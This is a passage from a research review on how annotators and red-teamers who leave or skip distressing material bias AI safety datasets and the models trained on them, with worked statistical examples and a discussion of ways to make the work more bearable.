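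Only 17% of the conversations had ratings from both sets of raters, so random differences between conversations could account for some of the gap. The raters' explanations make a real difference between the two groups more credible. Group members more often objected to indirect references and to supposedly positive stereotypes, while outsiders seemed more likely to object when the model failed to challenge a user's offensive remark.

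Weidinger and colleagues found no similar benefit from matching attackers to the target group, as success did not differ significantly between people who attacked their own group and people who attacked another. Given how distressed some Korean participants in the study by Kim and colleagues became, this is a reason to ask group members to rate attacks before asking them to write any. However, group members could have found different kinds of failure without finding more of them, which the success rate would not show.

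Full coverage also quickly becomes expensive. A developer who wants 100 conversations for every combination of 10 harms and 12 groups needs 12,000, which is already more than *STAR* collected. Covering five languages raises this to 60,000. Weidinger and colleagues note that the number multiplies in this way only if the developer wants reliable results for each combination. A developer who needs only an average for each harm can spread the same conversations over many groups. The cost of covering every combination still tempts developers to drop some, and those that are hard to staff are obvious candidates.

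### Comparing counts between datasets

Harm categories can have similar counts even if people were unwilling to do the work. In *MetaHarm* (2025), domain experts, crowdworkers and GPT-4-Turbo labelled 19,422 YouTube videos. Five of the six harm categories were about equally common among the harmful videos, and clickbait was rarer. The videos already existed, so nobody had to invent harmful examples to fill a category.

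Disagreement over labels can also shrink a category. A *MetaHarm* video received a final category only if at least two of the three sources of labels agreed on it. If experts label a video hateful, crowdworkers label it physically dangerous and the model labels it sexual, all three have marked it as harmful, but it counts towards no category. Harms that are hard to tell apart could therefore look rare in the final dataset even if annotators labelled every example.

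Categories from several datasets are also hard to add up, because each project defines them differently. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) maps the labels of existing datasets onto six common categories. Its self-harm category includes suicide, disordered behaviour and part of another dataset's "mental health" label. Some of the apparent differences between datasets will therefore come from how categories were defined and labels were mapped.

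The same audit shows how reused material can make coverage look better than it is. One Swahili resource contains 101,014 labelled items, all from three collections that the audit had already included. Counting it as new would have roughly quadrupled the apparent amount of Swahili data. A developer who finds self-harm examples in four datasets should likewise check whether the datasets reuse the same examples. Giving rare examples more weight in training would not fill gaps in coverage, because it would not add any missing attacks to the data.

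### What a developer would need to record

A standard questionnaire that accompanies Anthropic's dataset asks whether any information is missing from individual records. Ganguli and colleagues answered "No". This is accurate, because unwritten attacks have no records. To learn why a category is small, a developer has to record what happened before the finished attack:

finished attacks = offers × share accepted × share of accepted offers completed

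An offer here means showing someone a specific topic and asking whether they will attack it. Open-ended red-teaming has no such offers, so the developer has to create them, for instance by suggesting a random topic before some of the conversations. The invented figures below show how three categories with the same number of attacks can have different problems:

| Topic | Offers | Declined | Started but gave up | Finished |
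|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious code | 50 | 5 | 5 | 40 |
| Self-harm | 400 | 340 | 20 | 40 |
| Explosives | 400 | 40 | 320 | 40 |

The developer rarely asked for malicious code and could get more just by asking more often. Most people turned down self-harm tasks. People were willing to try the explosives tasks but couldn't finish them, perhaps because they lacked the knowledge. A dataset with only the final column would not show these differences.

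People may refuse a task because they think it will take too long, so a high refusal rate doesn't prove that the topic upset them. The developer could add a short optional question about whether they declined because of distress, time, lack of knowledge or legal worries. People don't always know or admit their reasons, so the developer could also vary the pay and the examples at random. If doubling the pay for self-harm attacks barely changes the refusal rate, time is probably not the main reason they refuse.

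Detecting a difference between refusal rates of 10% and 20% takes about 200 offers per topic if each goes to a different person. Two hundred offers to the same 20 people would give much less information, because someone who refuses once will often refuse again. The record therefore needs an anonymous identifier for each person, which Anthropic's dataset already has.

Skipped reviews are easier to record, because the transcript exists whether or not anyone reads it. Anthropic's workers wrote a short description before each attack. A developer could use descriptions like these to find out which topics reviewers skip and which planned attacks people abandon, without making anyone read the full conversation.

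The log will be reliable only if workers can decline topics without penalty. Workers who suspect they will lose future assignments if they refuse a topic may accept it and write a weak attack. The developer would then record that the worker was willing and that the model resisted the attack, without knowing that the worker had barely tried.

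## How missing labels distort a dataset and the model trained on it

Losing annotators biases a dataset when the people who leave or skip items would have judged them differently from those who remain. Otherwise, the remaining labels may still give the same picture as the full set would have. Survey statisticians have a formula for the size of this bias, because people who don't answer questionnaires cause the same problem.

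### The size of the bias

The formula uses each person's *propensity*, the probability that they will label a given item. Call this *p*, and let *y* be the probability that the same person would call the item harmful. If everyone labelled, the harmful share would be the average of *y*. In practice, people contribute labels in proportion to their propensity, so the developer should expect to see roughly this share:

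average of (*p* × *y*) / average of *p*

Subtracting the average of *y* gives the bias:

bias ≈ covariance of *p* and *y* / average of *p*

The covariance is the average of *p* × *y* minus the product of the averages of *p* and *y*. It is negative when the people most likely to call an item harmful are the least likely to label it. Bethlehem's *Working with Response Probabilities* derives the same result and shows that it holds both when some people in a sample refuse and when the whole sample consists of volunteers. The formula therefore covers attrition, skipping and self-selection.

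Suppose a project starts with 100 raters, 40 of whom are more sensitive to a certain type of item than the other 60 (all the figures are invented):

| Group | At the start | Chance of staying | Still there later | Would call the item harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive raters | 40 | 0.4 | 16 | 80% |
| Other raters | 60 | 0.8 | 48 | 50% |

All 100 raters together would call 62% of these items harmful, while the 64 who remain call 57.5% harmful, a bias of −4.5 percentage points. The formula gives the same result. The average of *p* × *y* is 0.368 and the product of the averages is 0.64 × 0.62 = 0.3968, so the covariance is −0.0288. Dividing by 0.64 gives −0.045.

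Majority voting can enlarge the gap. If three randomly chosen raters label each item and a share *s* of labels are "harmful", the majority label will be "harmful" for 3*s*² − 2*s*³ of the items. That is about 68% with the original raters and 61% with those who remain. With five raters per item, the gap is slightly wider, at 72% and 64%. The extra votes reduce random noise, but they come from the same depleted team, so they don't replace the missing opinions.

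If propensity and judgement are unrelated, the covariance and the bias are both zero. Suppose everyone in both groups had a 0.64 probability of staying. The harmful share would still be 62%, but the developer would have lost 36% of the labels. Random error would grow by about a quarter, and the developer could reduce it again by hiring more people of the same kind.

The number of people who leave is therefore a poor guide to the damage. If the chances of staying in the example were halved, from 0.4 and 0.8 to 0.2 and 0.4, only 32 raters would remain, but they would still call 57.5% of the items harmful. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse in Social Science Surveys* (2013) describes a review of 59 studies that found very little correlation between nonresponse rates and bias in the results. It also describes a comparison of two versions of a survey, with response rates of 25% and 50%,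 whose results were statistically indistinguishable on 77 of 84 measures.

Low participation, however, leaves more room for bias. Bethlehem compares a Dutch web survey that about 1.3% of adults chose to fill in with a survey of a random sample that had a 60% response rate, and calculates that the largest possible bias was more than ten times as great in the web survey. An open listing on a crowd platform is much more like the web survey.

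A bias measured on one batch of items may not apply to the next. *Big data, big problems* (2021) uses a similar two-group calculation for vaccination surveys and finds that the error grows as vaccination becomes more common, even if people's willingness to respond doesn't change. A labelling team could likewise have a small bias on mild insults and a larger one on threats, even if no more annotators leave.

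### Whether the people who leave would judge differently

For bias to occur, annotators must differ in their judgements, and those differences must be related to who does the labelling. There is strong evidence that annotators differ. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 crowdworkers in the United States to rate 15 posts and then answer questions about their beliefs. Workers who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as less racist (a correlation of −0.57), while those with more empathy rated them as more racist (0.29). Black and white workers differed only slightly in how offensive they found these posts (3.85 and 3.59 out of 5), so a team can keep its racial mix and still lose a point of view. A second study, with 173 workers and 571 posts, found the same pattern for racist beliefs.

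The direction of such differences depends on the harm. Sap and colleagues found that conservative workers rated anti-Black posts as less racist than liberal workers did. In *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues (2023) had 109 workers look for hate speech against women in tweets sent to public figures. Right-leaning workers flagged 41.5% of tweets, compared with 28.9% for left-leaning workers. If conservative annotators left a project more often than others, the share of labels marking items as hateful might rise for racism and fall for misogyny. Goyal and colleagues also found differences in both directions between their pools of raters.

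Bias here means a departure from the labels the full group would have given, not necessarily from the truth. In the study by Hettiachchi and colleagues, left-leaning workers agreed with expert labels about 70% of the time and right-leaning workers about 63%. Losing some of the people who flagged the most tweets might therefore have brought the labels closer to the experts'. A developer has to decide whose judgement the dataset should represent before calling a change in the labels an error.

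We know much less about whether the same traits predict leaving, which nobody seems to have measured for safety labelling. Empathy is a plausible candidate, because people who feel more for the target of abuse may also find it harder to keep reading, but this is a guess. The nearest evidence comes from Hettiachchi and colleagues' interviews with nine other crowdworkers. One said he signed out of tasks that clashed with his values, and he also leaned towards calling borderline tweets hate speech. If he left, the share of tweets labelled harmful would fall. Another considered hate speech "a thinly veiled attempt at censorship" but said he would do as he was told and take the money. If someone like him left instead, that share would probably rise.

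Developers could measure the connection themselves for people who leave partway through, because those people have already labelled something. If everyone labels the same control items on joining, the bias at that point is:

share who left × (stayers' average − leavers' average)

In the example, 36 raters left, 24 of them sensitive. The 36 would have called 70% of the items harmful, compared with 57.5% for those who stayed. Multiplying that 12.5-point difference by the 36% of raters who left again gives 4.5 points. The National Research Council notes that dropout from repeated surveys is easier to understand than initial refusal because the first round provides a good deal of information about people who later drop out. The method can't help with people who saw a listing and ignored it.

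### When annotators skip the severe items

Skipping can distort a dataset even if annotators would agree on every label, because it changes which items get labelled. Suppose a queue contains 900 mild items and 100 severe ones, and annotators skip 10% of the mild items and 50% of the severe ones. If nobody else labels the skipped items, the dataset has 810 mild items and 50 severe ones, and the severe share falls from 10% to 5.8%.

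Missing labels make testing less precise. A developer usually wants to know a classifier's *recall*, the share of severe items it catches. If the true recall is 80%, a test on 100 severe items will usually come within about 8 percentage points of it, and a test on 50 within about 11.

Those margins assume that the 50 labelled items are typical of all 100, but annotators may well have skipped the worst ones. If the classifier catches 80% of the labelled items but only 60% of the skipped ones, its true recall is 70%, while the test result would be about 80%. Labelling more of the items that annotators are willing to read would narrow the margin without correcting the estimate. The test could also underestimate recall, since very graphic items may be the easiest for a classifier to recognise.

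Missing labels can also make a classifier underestimate how likely a post is to be severe. Suppose a classifier can barely tell apart the posts in a set, half of them mild and half severe. Annotators label 90% of the mild posts and 50% of the severe ones, so only 50 of every 140 labelled posts are severe. A classifier that learns this accurately will give such posts a 36% chance of being severe instead of 50%. If the developer blocks everything at 50% or above, these posts now get through. In a pipeline like OpenAI's, where the classifier's scores help decide what annotators see next, lower scores might also put fewer severe items in the next batch, though no study cited here has tested this.

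### Giving the remaining labels more weight

A developer who knows the propensities can in principle correct much of this with *inverse propensity weighting*. If a sensitive rater has a 0.4 chance of staying, each one who stays counts as 1/0.4 = 2.5 people. Each of the others counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25. The 16 sensitive raters then count as 40 people and the other 48 as 60, and the weighted harmful share is 62% again. Similarly, weighting severe items by 1/0.5 and mild ones by 1/0.9 restores the original 10% share of severe items.

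The weights can't restore the lost precision, because the dataset still has only 50 severe items. In the rater example, the uneven weights make 64 people about as informative as 57 equally weighted ones.

Weighting also works less well for small panels than for averages. Ueda, Takeuchi and Kashima (2023), in *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation*, apply it to majority votes. Each possible label *k* for an item *j* receives the score:

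score<sub>*jk*</sub> = sum of 1/*p<sub>ij</sub>* over every worker *i* who gave item *j* the label *k*

The label with the highest score wins. If we do this with the three-person panels from the example and settle ties with a coin toss, the share of items labelled "harmful" rises from 61% to about 64%. It stays below the original 68% because 42% of the panels now have no sensitive rater, up from 22% at the start, so nobody's vote on those panels can count for more.

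Ueda and colleagues first tested their method on simulated data with 20 workers, 100 items and an average of three labels per item. They varied how closely a worker's chance of answering was related to their chance of being right, and repeated the simulation 1,000 times. Weighting helped when the workers who answered more were less accurate, and it helped more as that relationship grew stronger. A plain majority vote did better when there was no relationship or when the workers who answered most were the most accurate.

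They then used four existing datasets of language tasks. Because the true propensities were unknown, they estimated them from the record of who had answered which items. The weighted results below come from the middle of three settings that they tried:

| Task | Correlation between answering more and being right | Two labels per item: plain vote, weighted vote | Eight labels per item: plain vote, weighted vote |
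|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | −0.38 | 76.9%, 80.9% | 89.6%, 90.8% |
| Which event came first? | −0.38 | 78.9%, 82.5% | 93.9%, 93.7% |
| Which meaning does a word have? | 0.06 | 97.3%, 97.9% | 99.4%, 99.3% |
| Is the sentiment positive? | 0.10 | 88.2%, 88.0% | 93.8%, 93.8% |

With two labels per item, weighting added about 4 percentage points in the two datasets with a negative correlation and made little difference in the others. With eight labels per item, most of this gain disappeared.

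This is good evidence that weighting can improve some crowdsourced labels, but weak evidence about dislike. None of the four datasets concerns harm. In the two where weighting helped most, some workers had answered a great many questions about as accurately as a coin toss, so part of the gain probably came from reducing the influence of careless people, whereas a safety project would want to raise the influence of careful people who had found the work hard to bear. Ueda and colleagues also point out that developers usually can't tell in advance whether weighting will help, because they need the true answers to check how accuracy relates to activity. There may be no true answer when annotators disagree about harm because of their values.

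### What the weights leave out

Real propensities are unknown, so developers must estimate them from observable characteristics, such as age, country or number of earlier skips. Sverchkov explains in *Testing Bias of Mean Estimates Due to Not Missing at Random Nonresponse* that most survey corrections assume that, among people who share these characteristics, whether someone responds is unrelated to their answer. This assumption often fails.

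The National Research Council describes one survey bias that weighting corrected and one that it did not. Women were more likely than men to respond to an American survey on adult education, and weighting by sex solved the problem. In surveys about volunteering, the usual weights could not remove the bias, because volunteers answer surveys more readily than other people even within the same demographic group. Discomfort with violent posts may also vary within demographic groups. If half of the men and half of the women on a team are sensitive to such posts, and those annotators tend to leave, weighting by sex will not correct the resulting bias.

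Weighting also relies on the sensitive raters who stay still judging items as those who left did. If strain or habit has lowered the rate at which the 16 sensitive raters call items harmful from 80% to 70%, the harmful share is 58% even with the correct weights, because each of their changed judgements counts 2.5 times.

Some researchers try to infer what nonrespondents would have said from the answers of reluctant respondents. Lafférs and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data*, use respondents' seven-level ratings of their interview for an American election survey as a stand-in for willingness to respond. They extend the pattern among less willing respondents to people who did not respond, and estimate that the two groups' answers differ considerably. A developer could similarly ask annotators how much they disliked each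 session and check whether harm ratings rise with dislike. But this method works only if the trend continues among people who were never observed, and someone who leaves in disgust may differ from someone who merely finds the work unpleasant.

### People with no chance to label, and items nobody labels

Weighting fails completely when a group's propensity is zero. If all 40 sensitive raters leave, the only labels come from the remaining 60, who call half of the items harmful. There are no labels from the sensitive raters to multiply, so the original 62% can't be recovered from the data.

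Developers sometimes deliberately keep some annotators from labelling certain kinds of prompt. *PLLuM* (2025) describes a family of Polish language models trained partly on data from annotators within the project's consortium and partly on data from people recruited through an outside contractor. The project assigned every prompt on a controversial, toxic or adversarial topic to annotators affiliated with NASK, a Polish research institute, who had received extra training. This may have protected the outside annotators and made the labels more consistent. But weighting the existing data cannot show how the outside annotators would have judged those prompts, just as it cannot supply red-team attacks that nobody wrote.

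De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, study the related *selective labels problem*, in which someone's decision determines whether anyone learns the outcome. For example, if a judge refuses bail, nobody finds out whether the defendant would have committed a crime while free. The data contain no such outcomes for defendants whom every judge would refuse, so a model can only extrapolate from other cases.

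De-Arteaga and colleagues examined calls to a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff decided which calls to investigate, and researchers knew whether a child was later removed from home only for those calls. They proposed labelling calls as low-risk if staff would almost certainly have dismissed them, adding these calls to the training data, and using inverse propensity weights for the remaining imbalance. On partly artificial data, a model trained without this remedy did very poorly on the calls that staff would confidently have dismissed. Tests that used only investigated calls did not detect the problem. On the real data, the remedy made no difference to overall performance, probably because staff rarely dismissed calls with such confidence.

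The warning about testing also applies to safety labelling, because a model can do well on the items that annotators accepted and badly on those they all avoided. The remedy applies less well, because it assumes that experts' consistent decisions correctly predict the outcome, and skipping an item isn't a judgement about harm. If nearly all annotators skip a post, it may be horrifying, but it may also be long, boring or in a language they read badly. A developer who automatically labelled such posts as harmful would train the classifier to treat all these qualities as signs of harm.

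### What reaches the trained model

Developers often reduce several annotators' labels to a single one before training. Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, note that majority voting implicitly assumes equally reliable annotators who judge independently. More sophisticated methods estimate how often each annotator makes mistakes and give less weight to those who make many. This is sensible when there is a right answer, but when people disagree about harm for good reasons, it could treat the few remaining sensitive raters as careless and reduce their influence further.

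The most direct test of how an unbalanced group of annotators affects a model, and whether reweighting can repair it, comes from Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*. PAIR stands for Population-Aligned Instance Replication, and it copies labels from groups that have too few annotators. Each group gets the weight:

group's share of the target population / group's share of the annotators

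Unlike inverse propensity weighting, this doesn't require the developer to know anyone's probability of leaving. In the example, sensitive raters made up 40% of the original group and 25% of those who remain, so their weight is 0.4/0.25 = 1.6. The weight for the others is 0.6/0.75 = 0.8. A sensitive rater should therefore count twice as much as any other rater, and including each sensitive rater's labels twice brings the harmful share back to 62%.

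To test the method, Eckman and colleagues simulated two types of annotator labelling the 3,000 tweets from Kern and colleagues' screen-layout experiment. One type was less likely than the real annotators to call a tweet offensive and the other more likely, by between 5 and 30 percentage points. The simulated population contained equal numbers of both. The balanced dataset had six labels from each type per tweet. One unbalanced dataset kept only three from the more sensitive type, and PAIR then copied those three. Another had nine labels from the less sensitive type and three from the more sensitive one. They trained five copies of RoBERTa, a small language model, on each dataset and averaged the results.

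*Calibration* here means how closely a model's estimated probability matched the share of real annotators who had called a tweet offensive. Models trained on the unbalanced data were less well calibrated, and the problem grew as the two types of annotator disagreed more. With PAIR, calibration was about as good as with the balanced data. But the models' F1 scores, which combine how many offensive tweets they catch with how many of their flags are right, were much the same for all the datasets.

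The two measures can differ because the harmful share can fall without crossing the cut-off. If it falls from 62% to 57.5%, a model that gives yes-or-no answers with a cut-off at 50% will still label the content harmful, but a developer who blocks only content that scores above 60% would now let it through. An accuracy test can therefore miss the effect of losing annotators, particularly if the developer later changes the cut-off.

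The results for hate speech, which made up only 16.7% of the labels, were less encouraging. PAIR did not clearly improve the results across all the tweets, and at some settings the unbalanced models were better calibrated than the balanced one. When Eckman and colleagues repeated the test using only tweets on which the real annotators had split fairly evenly, PAIR appeared to help. Who the annotators are may matter most for these tweets, but there were only 360 of them.

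The simulation is good evidence that missing perspectives can affect a classifier and that a simple adjustment can sometimes correct the problem. But it tested PAIR under favourable conditions. Eckman and colleagues removed annotators at random within each type and knew every annotator's type, while a real developer would have to find characteristics that predict people's judgements and get reliable population figures for them. The researchers also created only one version of each dataset, so chance may have affected some of the smaller differences.

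Evidence from a classifier in use is thinner. In a pilot analysis, Sap and colleagues compared Perspective's toxicity scores for anti-Black posts with their annotators' ratings of racism. The correlation was 0.29 for annotators who scored high on racist beliefs and 0.17 for those who scored low, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The result suggests that a classifier can reflect some people's views more than others', but it doesn't show whether annotators' leaving contributed to this.

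Chatbots trained on comparisons could be affected differently, though no study cited here has tested this. A preference model typically learns to score replies so that the gap between two scores corresponds to the odds that raters prefer one to the other. If 62% of raters consider reply A more harmful than reply B, the gap is the natural logarithm of 0.62/0.38, or 0.49. If only 57.5% of the raters who remain think so, the gap shrinks to 0.30, and the chatbot still learns to avoid reply A, but less strongly. On a closer question, where the share falls from 52% of the original raters to 47.5% of those who remain, the chatbot would learn to favour reply A, which most of the original raters thought was worse.

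## Changing the work so that people can stay

Weighting can't recover the judgements of a group whose members have all left, so a developer has good reason to make the work more bearable before they go. We can judge each remedy by whether it lowers distress, keeps people in the job and leaves their labels accurate. A remedy may help with one of these and harm another. Blurring a photograph, for example, could spare an annotator some distress but hide the wound that makes the image a violation. Researchers have tested several remedies for their effect on distress, and some for accuracy too. None of the results described below shows whether people stayed longer, so claims about retention are inferences.

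### Blurring, greyscale and softened text

Facebook lets moderators blur images or view them in greyscale. Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation*, tested both options on American Mechanical Turk workers, few of whom had moderated content. In the first experiment, 309 people saw the same 32 images, most of them disturbing, and decided whether each broke rules modelled on Facebook's. The researchers randomly assigned people to see the images unmodified, in greyscale or blurred. Participants rated their mood and anxiety before and after the task. They then read science articles for five minutes and pressed a key whenever one of the images came to mind involuntarily.

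Neither blurring nor greyscale helped. Mood worsened and anxiety rose by similar amounts whether people saw blurred, greyscale or unmodified images. The data on negative mood were about 20 times more likely if the format made no difference than if it did, though this ratio depends on an assumption about how large an effect would be. People who saw blurred images had about 42% more intrusive memories than those who saw unmodified ones, but the plausible range runs from 6% fewer to 112% more. They also reported putting a lot of effort into imagining the missing details, which may be why blurring didn't help, though the experiment can't establish this.

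In the second experiment, 365 people chose their own format. About 70% chose unmodified images, and half of these said they wanted to judge accurately. Those who chose blurring or greyscale fared no better on mood, anxiety or the number of intrusive memories, and found the memories more distressing. Lewitzka and colleagues think more sensitive people probably chose the modified images. Yet most of those who chose greyscale, and about half of those who chose blurring, said it had softened the impact.

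Blurring did not appear to reduce accuracy, but the experiments were a weak test of this. On average, participants in every group recognised more than 13 of the 14 clearest violations. While preparing the images, however, the researchers had replaced or adjusted any that people couldn't identify when blurred. They also excluded 55 people from the first experiment for wrong answers, which could have removed some people the blur had misled. *Leveraging Large-scale Multimedia Datasets to Refine Content Moderation Models* (2022) objects that blurring often hides what a moderator needs to see.

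Earlier trials were more encouraging. In *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier* (2020), Das, Dang and Lease tested several ways of blurring images. Lewitzka and colleagues report that people who could adjust the blur with a slider felt more positive afterwards than people who saw unblurred images, but people given a fixed blur did not. According to a talk abstract from CVPR, a computer vision conference, interactive blurring reduced neither accuracy nor speed. Control over each image may therefore matter more than the blur itself, and Lewitzka and colleagues offered only one choice for the whole task. But moderators often have 10 to 30 seconds per decision, which leaves little time to adjust a slider.

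Karunakaran and Ramakrishnan tested fixed changes to images on working moderators, who saw unmodified images for two weeks and then either greyscale or blurred images for another two. Positive feelings rose with greyscale and fell with blurring, which the moderators found frustrating. Negative feelings didn't change with either. Everyone saw the unmodified images first, so expectations or a change in the material could explain part of the result. Greyscale is easy to apply and some workers like it, so it is reasonable to offer it as an option, but not to use it to justify giving people more hours of violent images.

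Text needs a different approach, because the meaning does the damage. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *HateBuffer*, had 80 people in South Korea moderate 100 news comments, half of them hateful. One group saw the original comments with the targets and offensive words marked. Another saw comments with the target hidden, and a third saw milder paraphrases of the offensive words. The last group saw both changes but could click to reveal the original. The balance of feelings in the table runs from −24 to 24, with higher scores meaning more positive feelings:

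| Version of the comments | Feelings before, after | Average severity rating of hateful comments (1–5) | Hateful comments deleted | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12.00, 1.95 | 3.94 | 62% | 18.1 |
| Target hidden | 10.65, 2.70 | 3.56 | 54% | 18.1 |
| Words softened | 10.35, 0.20 | 3.66 | 67% | 26.1 |
| Both, with originals on a click | 10.35, −0.30 | 3.58 | 71% | 25.2 |

All four groups felt much worse afterwards, and they did not differ significantly in their feelings or fatigue. Nor did they differ significantly in the share of hateful comments they deleted, but with 20 people per group, the study could have missed a large effect. Based on the published figures, hiding the target could plausibly have lowered that share by as much as about 27 percentage points or raised it by as much as about 11.

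The lower severity ratings are a clearer warning for safety labelling. If a developer trained a classifier on the original comments but used ratings of the softened versions, the classifier would learn to underrate how severe people find the originals. Even the group that could reveal the originals gave lower ratings. Softening also added almost five seconds per comment, so annotators paid per comment would earn about 30% less per hour.

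Three-quarters of the people who saw softened words thought the change had protected their mental well-being. Like the people who chose greyscale, they believed in a benefit that the measurements didn't show. Someone who believes this might still stay in the job because of it, which would help the developer keep its annotators but could also keep people in work that is harming them.

### Limits on exposure, warnings and support

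Rotating annotators to limit each person's time on disturbing material reduces total harm only if harm grows faster than the hours of exposure. Suppose a team needs 12 hours of self-harm labelling a day, which two people could do in six hours each or six people in two hours each. If the sixth hour does no more harm than the first, both schedules cause the same total harm, and rotation only spreads it across more people. Spence and DeMarco found higher distress among moderators with daily exposure, but this fits the evidence we would expect whether or not harm grows faster than hours.

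Pendse and colleagues borrow the idea of a limited dose from conflict photography, where some practitioners treat traumatic images like radiation. From social work, they take the advice to vary each person's caseload, so that the work uses more of their skills and feels less futile. Nobody seems to have tested either proposal on red-teamers. Rotation benefits the labels by bringing in more judges, six instead of two in the example. But each judge must learn the rules for more categories, which could cause mistakes at first.

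Breaks alone may not undo the effects of the material. In *Awe Versus Aww* (2022), Cook and Cai had more than 300 experienced moderators judge 200 invented social media posts, and added pictures of baby animals or landscapes to their breaks. They concluded that accumulated negative emotion probably cancelled most of the pictures' effect. The longer people had been moderating, the more negative their experience was. Park and colleagues describe a trial by Lee and others in which pleasant videos during breaks did reduce negative emotions among people labelling videos of car accidents. The tasks differed in too many ways to say why only one trial worked. Neither result shows whether a break without pictures or videos helps.

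Warnings and previews let people either prepare for disturbing material or decline it. If the most sensitive annotators decline after a warning, those who remain will be less distressed on average even if the warning calmed nobody. The closest test of preparation comes from the study by Park and colleagues, in which one group saw a softened comment before deciding whether to reveal the original. One participant valued the time to prepare, but the group as a whole felt no better than the others. Advance notice is still part of informed consent, so a developer should keep it even if it doesn't improve mood. A preview could also influence the label, for example if it calls a post "severe" before the annotator has read it. The developer could check this by comparing labels from annotators who see only the name of the harm category with labels from those who see a fuller description.

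The evidence on counselling is hard to interpret. Pendse and colleagues cite a survey by Spence and others in which moderators were less distressed if they talked to colleagues or had mental health services available, but using those services was not significantly linked to lower distress. Counselling may have done little, or the most distressed people may have been the ones who sought it, which would hide a benefit. The survey also doesn't show that talking to colleagues reduces distress, because people who are coping well may find it easier to talk. TaskUs combines support with regular resilience training, but the study by Savio and colleagues can't show whether the training kept people in the job.

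Some people avoid counselling even when they need it. Moderators have told researchers that they worried about traumatising the counsellor, didn't want to revisit the material or feared that their employer would hear what they said. Gillespie and colleagues reject the argument that a red-teaming event was safe because nobody used the therapists on call, since people with demanding targets or insecure jobs may feel unable to take the time. Confidential counselling from someone independent of the employer would deal with some of the moderators' fears, but not with the lack of time. Monitoring workers' moods could identify people who need help, but it can also become surveillance.

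Peer support is cheap and has some evidence behind it, though only correlational. Pendse and colleagues suggest paying current and former workers to support their colleagues. These conversations could affect labels if workers discuss difficult items that some of them have yet to judge, because they may start to agree for social reasons. Developers could ask workers not to share their verdicts on such items in these conversations. No study cited here has measured whether counselling or peer support changes harm labels.

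### Leaving the role after red-teaming

Red-teamers have to speak as the wrongdoer, so softening what they see on screen can't remove the whole burden. Pendse and colleagues look to acting for methods that could help. They cite reports of actors who played patients with depression or cancer for medical trainees and then developed similar symptoms in daily life. Performers separate themselves from their characters through *de-roling*, a routine that reminds them who they are outside the part, and *debriefing*, in which they discuss with others how playing it felt.

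A red-teamer could think of the malicious user they play as a separate person working alongside them. Someone who works from home has no workplace to leave, but they could use one computer account for attacks and another for ordinary messages, and close the first when the session ends. The team could then discuss how it felt to succeed as well as which attack worked. Confidentiality agreements usually cover the attacks, but Pendse and colleagues think red-teamers may still be free to discuss their feelings with red-teamers at other companies.

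Nobody has yet shown that these routines lower red-teamers' distress or keep them in the job, but they seem unlikely to do much harm if they are voluntary and paid. They might also improve the data, because red-teaming depends on inventing attacks, and Pendse and colleagues cite research linking persistent, uncontrollable stress with lower creativity. They present this as a question for future research. It would be fairly easy to study by randomly giving some teams a short debrief after each session and comparing their distress, departures and variety of attacks with those of other teams over several months.

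Pendse and colleagues also recommend telling red-teamers which safety features resulted from their work. A sense of purpose might keep them working longer, as it did with the people who labelled medical images in Chandler and Kapelner's study, but nobody seems to have tested this on red-teamers.

Stable employment could help more than any routine, because many red-teamers work on short contracts without health insurance. Pendse and colleagues suggest an organisation like SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, which could bargain for paid time to leave the role and help contract workers get health cover. But they acknowledge that short projects let companies recruit a more varied group and find more unexpected failures. A permanent team may stay longer but think of a narrower range of attacks. A developer could reduce this problem by employing a core team and offering outside testers the same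 insurance and support during their contracts.

### Sharing out the disliked categories

Developers can also change who gets each harm category, but research on crowd work offers less help with this than we might expect. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (Hettiachchi, Kostakos and Goncalves, 2021) defines task assignment as matching workers to the tasks on which they are likely to produce better results. It treats workers' satisfaction as an indirect measure of performance because satisfaction is linked to turnover. It also cites research that found no direct link between workers' mood and their accuracy, which is mildly reassuring but doesn't concern harmful material. No trial cited here compares ways of sharing out disliked harm categories, so the figures in the examples below are invented.

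The simplest design lets annotators choose their categories and sets a quota of labels for each category. Suppose a project has 60 annotators and needs five labels for each of 600 posts about self-harm, or 3,000 labels. If only 12 annotators are willing, they can fill the quota with 250 labels each. The category then looks complete, but its labels reflect 12 people instead of 60. If the share of these posts that each annotator calls harmful typically differs from the average by 15 percentage points, the average for 12 randomly chosen annotators will be off by about 4 points by chance, compared with 2 points for 60. The average may also be biased because these 12 volunteered.

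Quotas can also make the choice less free, because once the popular categories fill up, anyone who needs more hours must label self-harm posts or stop earning. The developer can reduce this pressure by reserving other work for people who decline. It can also limit each person to 100 self-harm labels, so that filling the quota takes at least 30 people. If only 12 volunteered, labelling would stop at 1,200, and the developer would learn that too few people were willing to do the work.

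Extra pay would probably attract some of the missing 18. Some of those recruits may dislike the material only a little, while others may dislike it a great deal but need the money. The second group could improve the dataset by widening the range of judgements, which makes the arrangement tempting but no fairer. Higher pay also doesn't guarantee careful labelling, as Beck and colleagues found with their small accuracy bonus.

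A developer could offer the premium as shorter hours. Someone who normally earns $20 an hour makes $150 in seven and a half hours. At $25 an hour, they would earn the same in six hours of labelling self-harm content. The shorter day compensates people for the unpleasantness and limits their exposure, while giving those who are short of money less reason to accept work they dread. Each hour of labelling costs 25% more, and the developer may have to hire more people to finish on time.

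Asking about preferences first can reduce dislike without leaving a category empty, because people don't all dislike the same things. Suppose three annotators rate their dislike of three categories from 0 to 4:

| Annotator | Hate speech | Self-harm | Sexual violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 1 |

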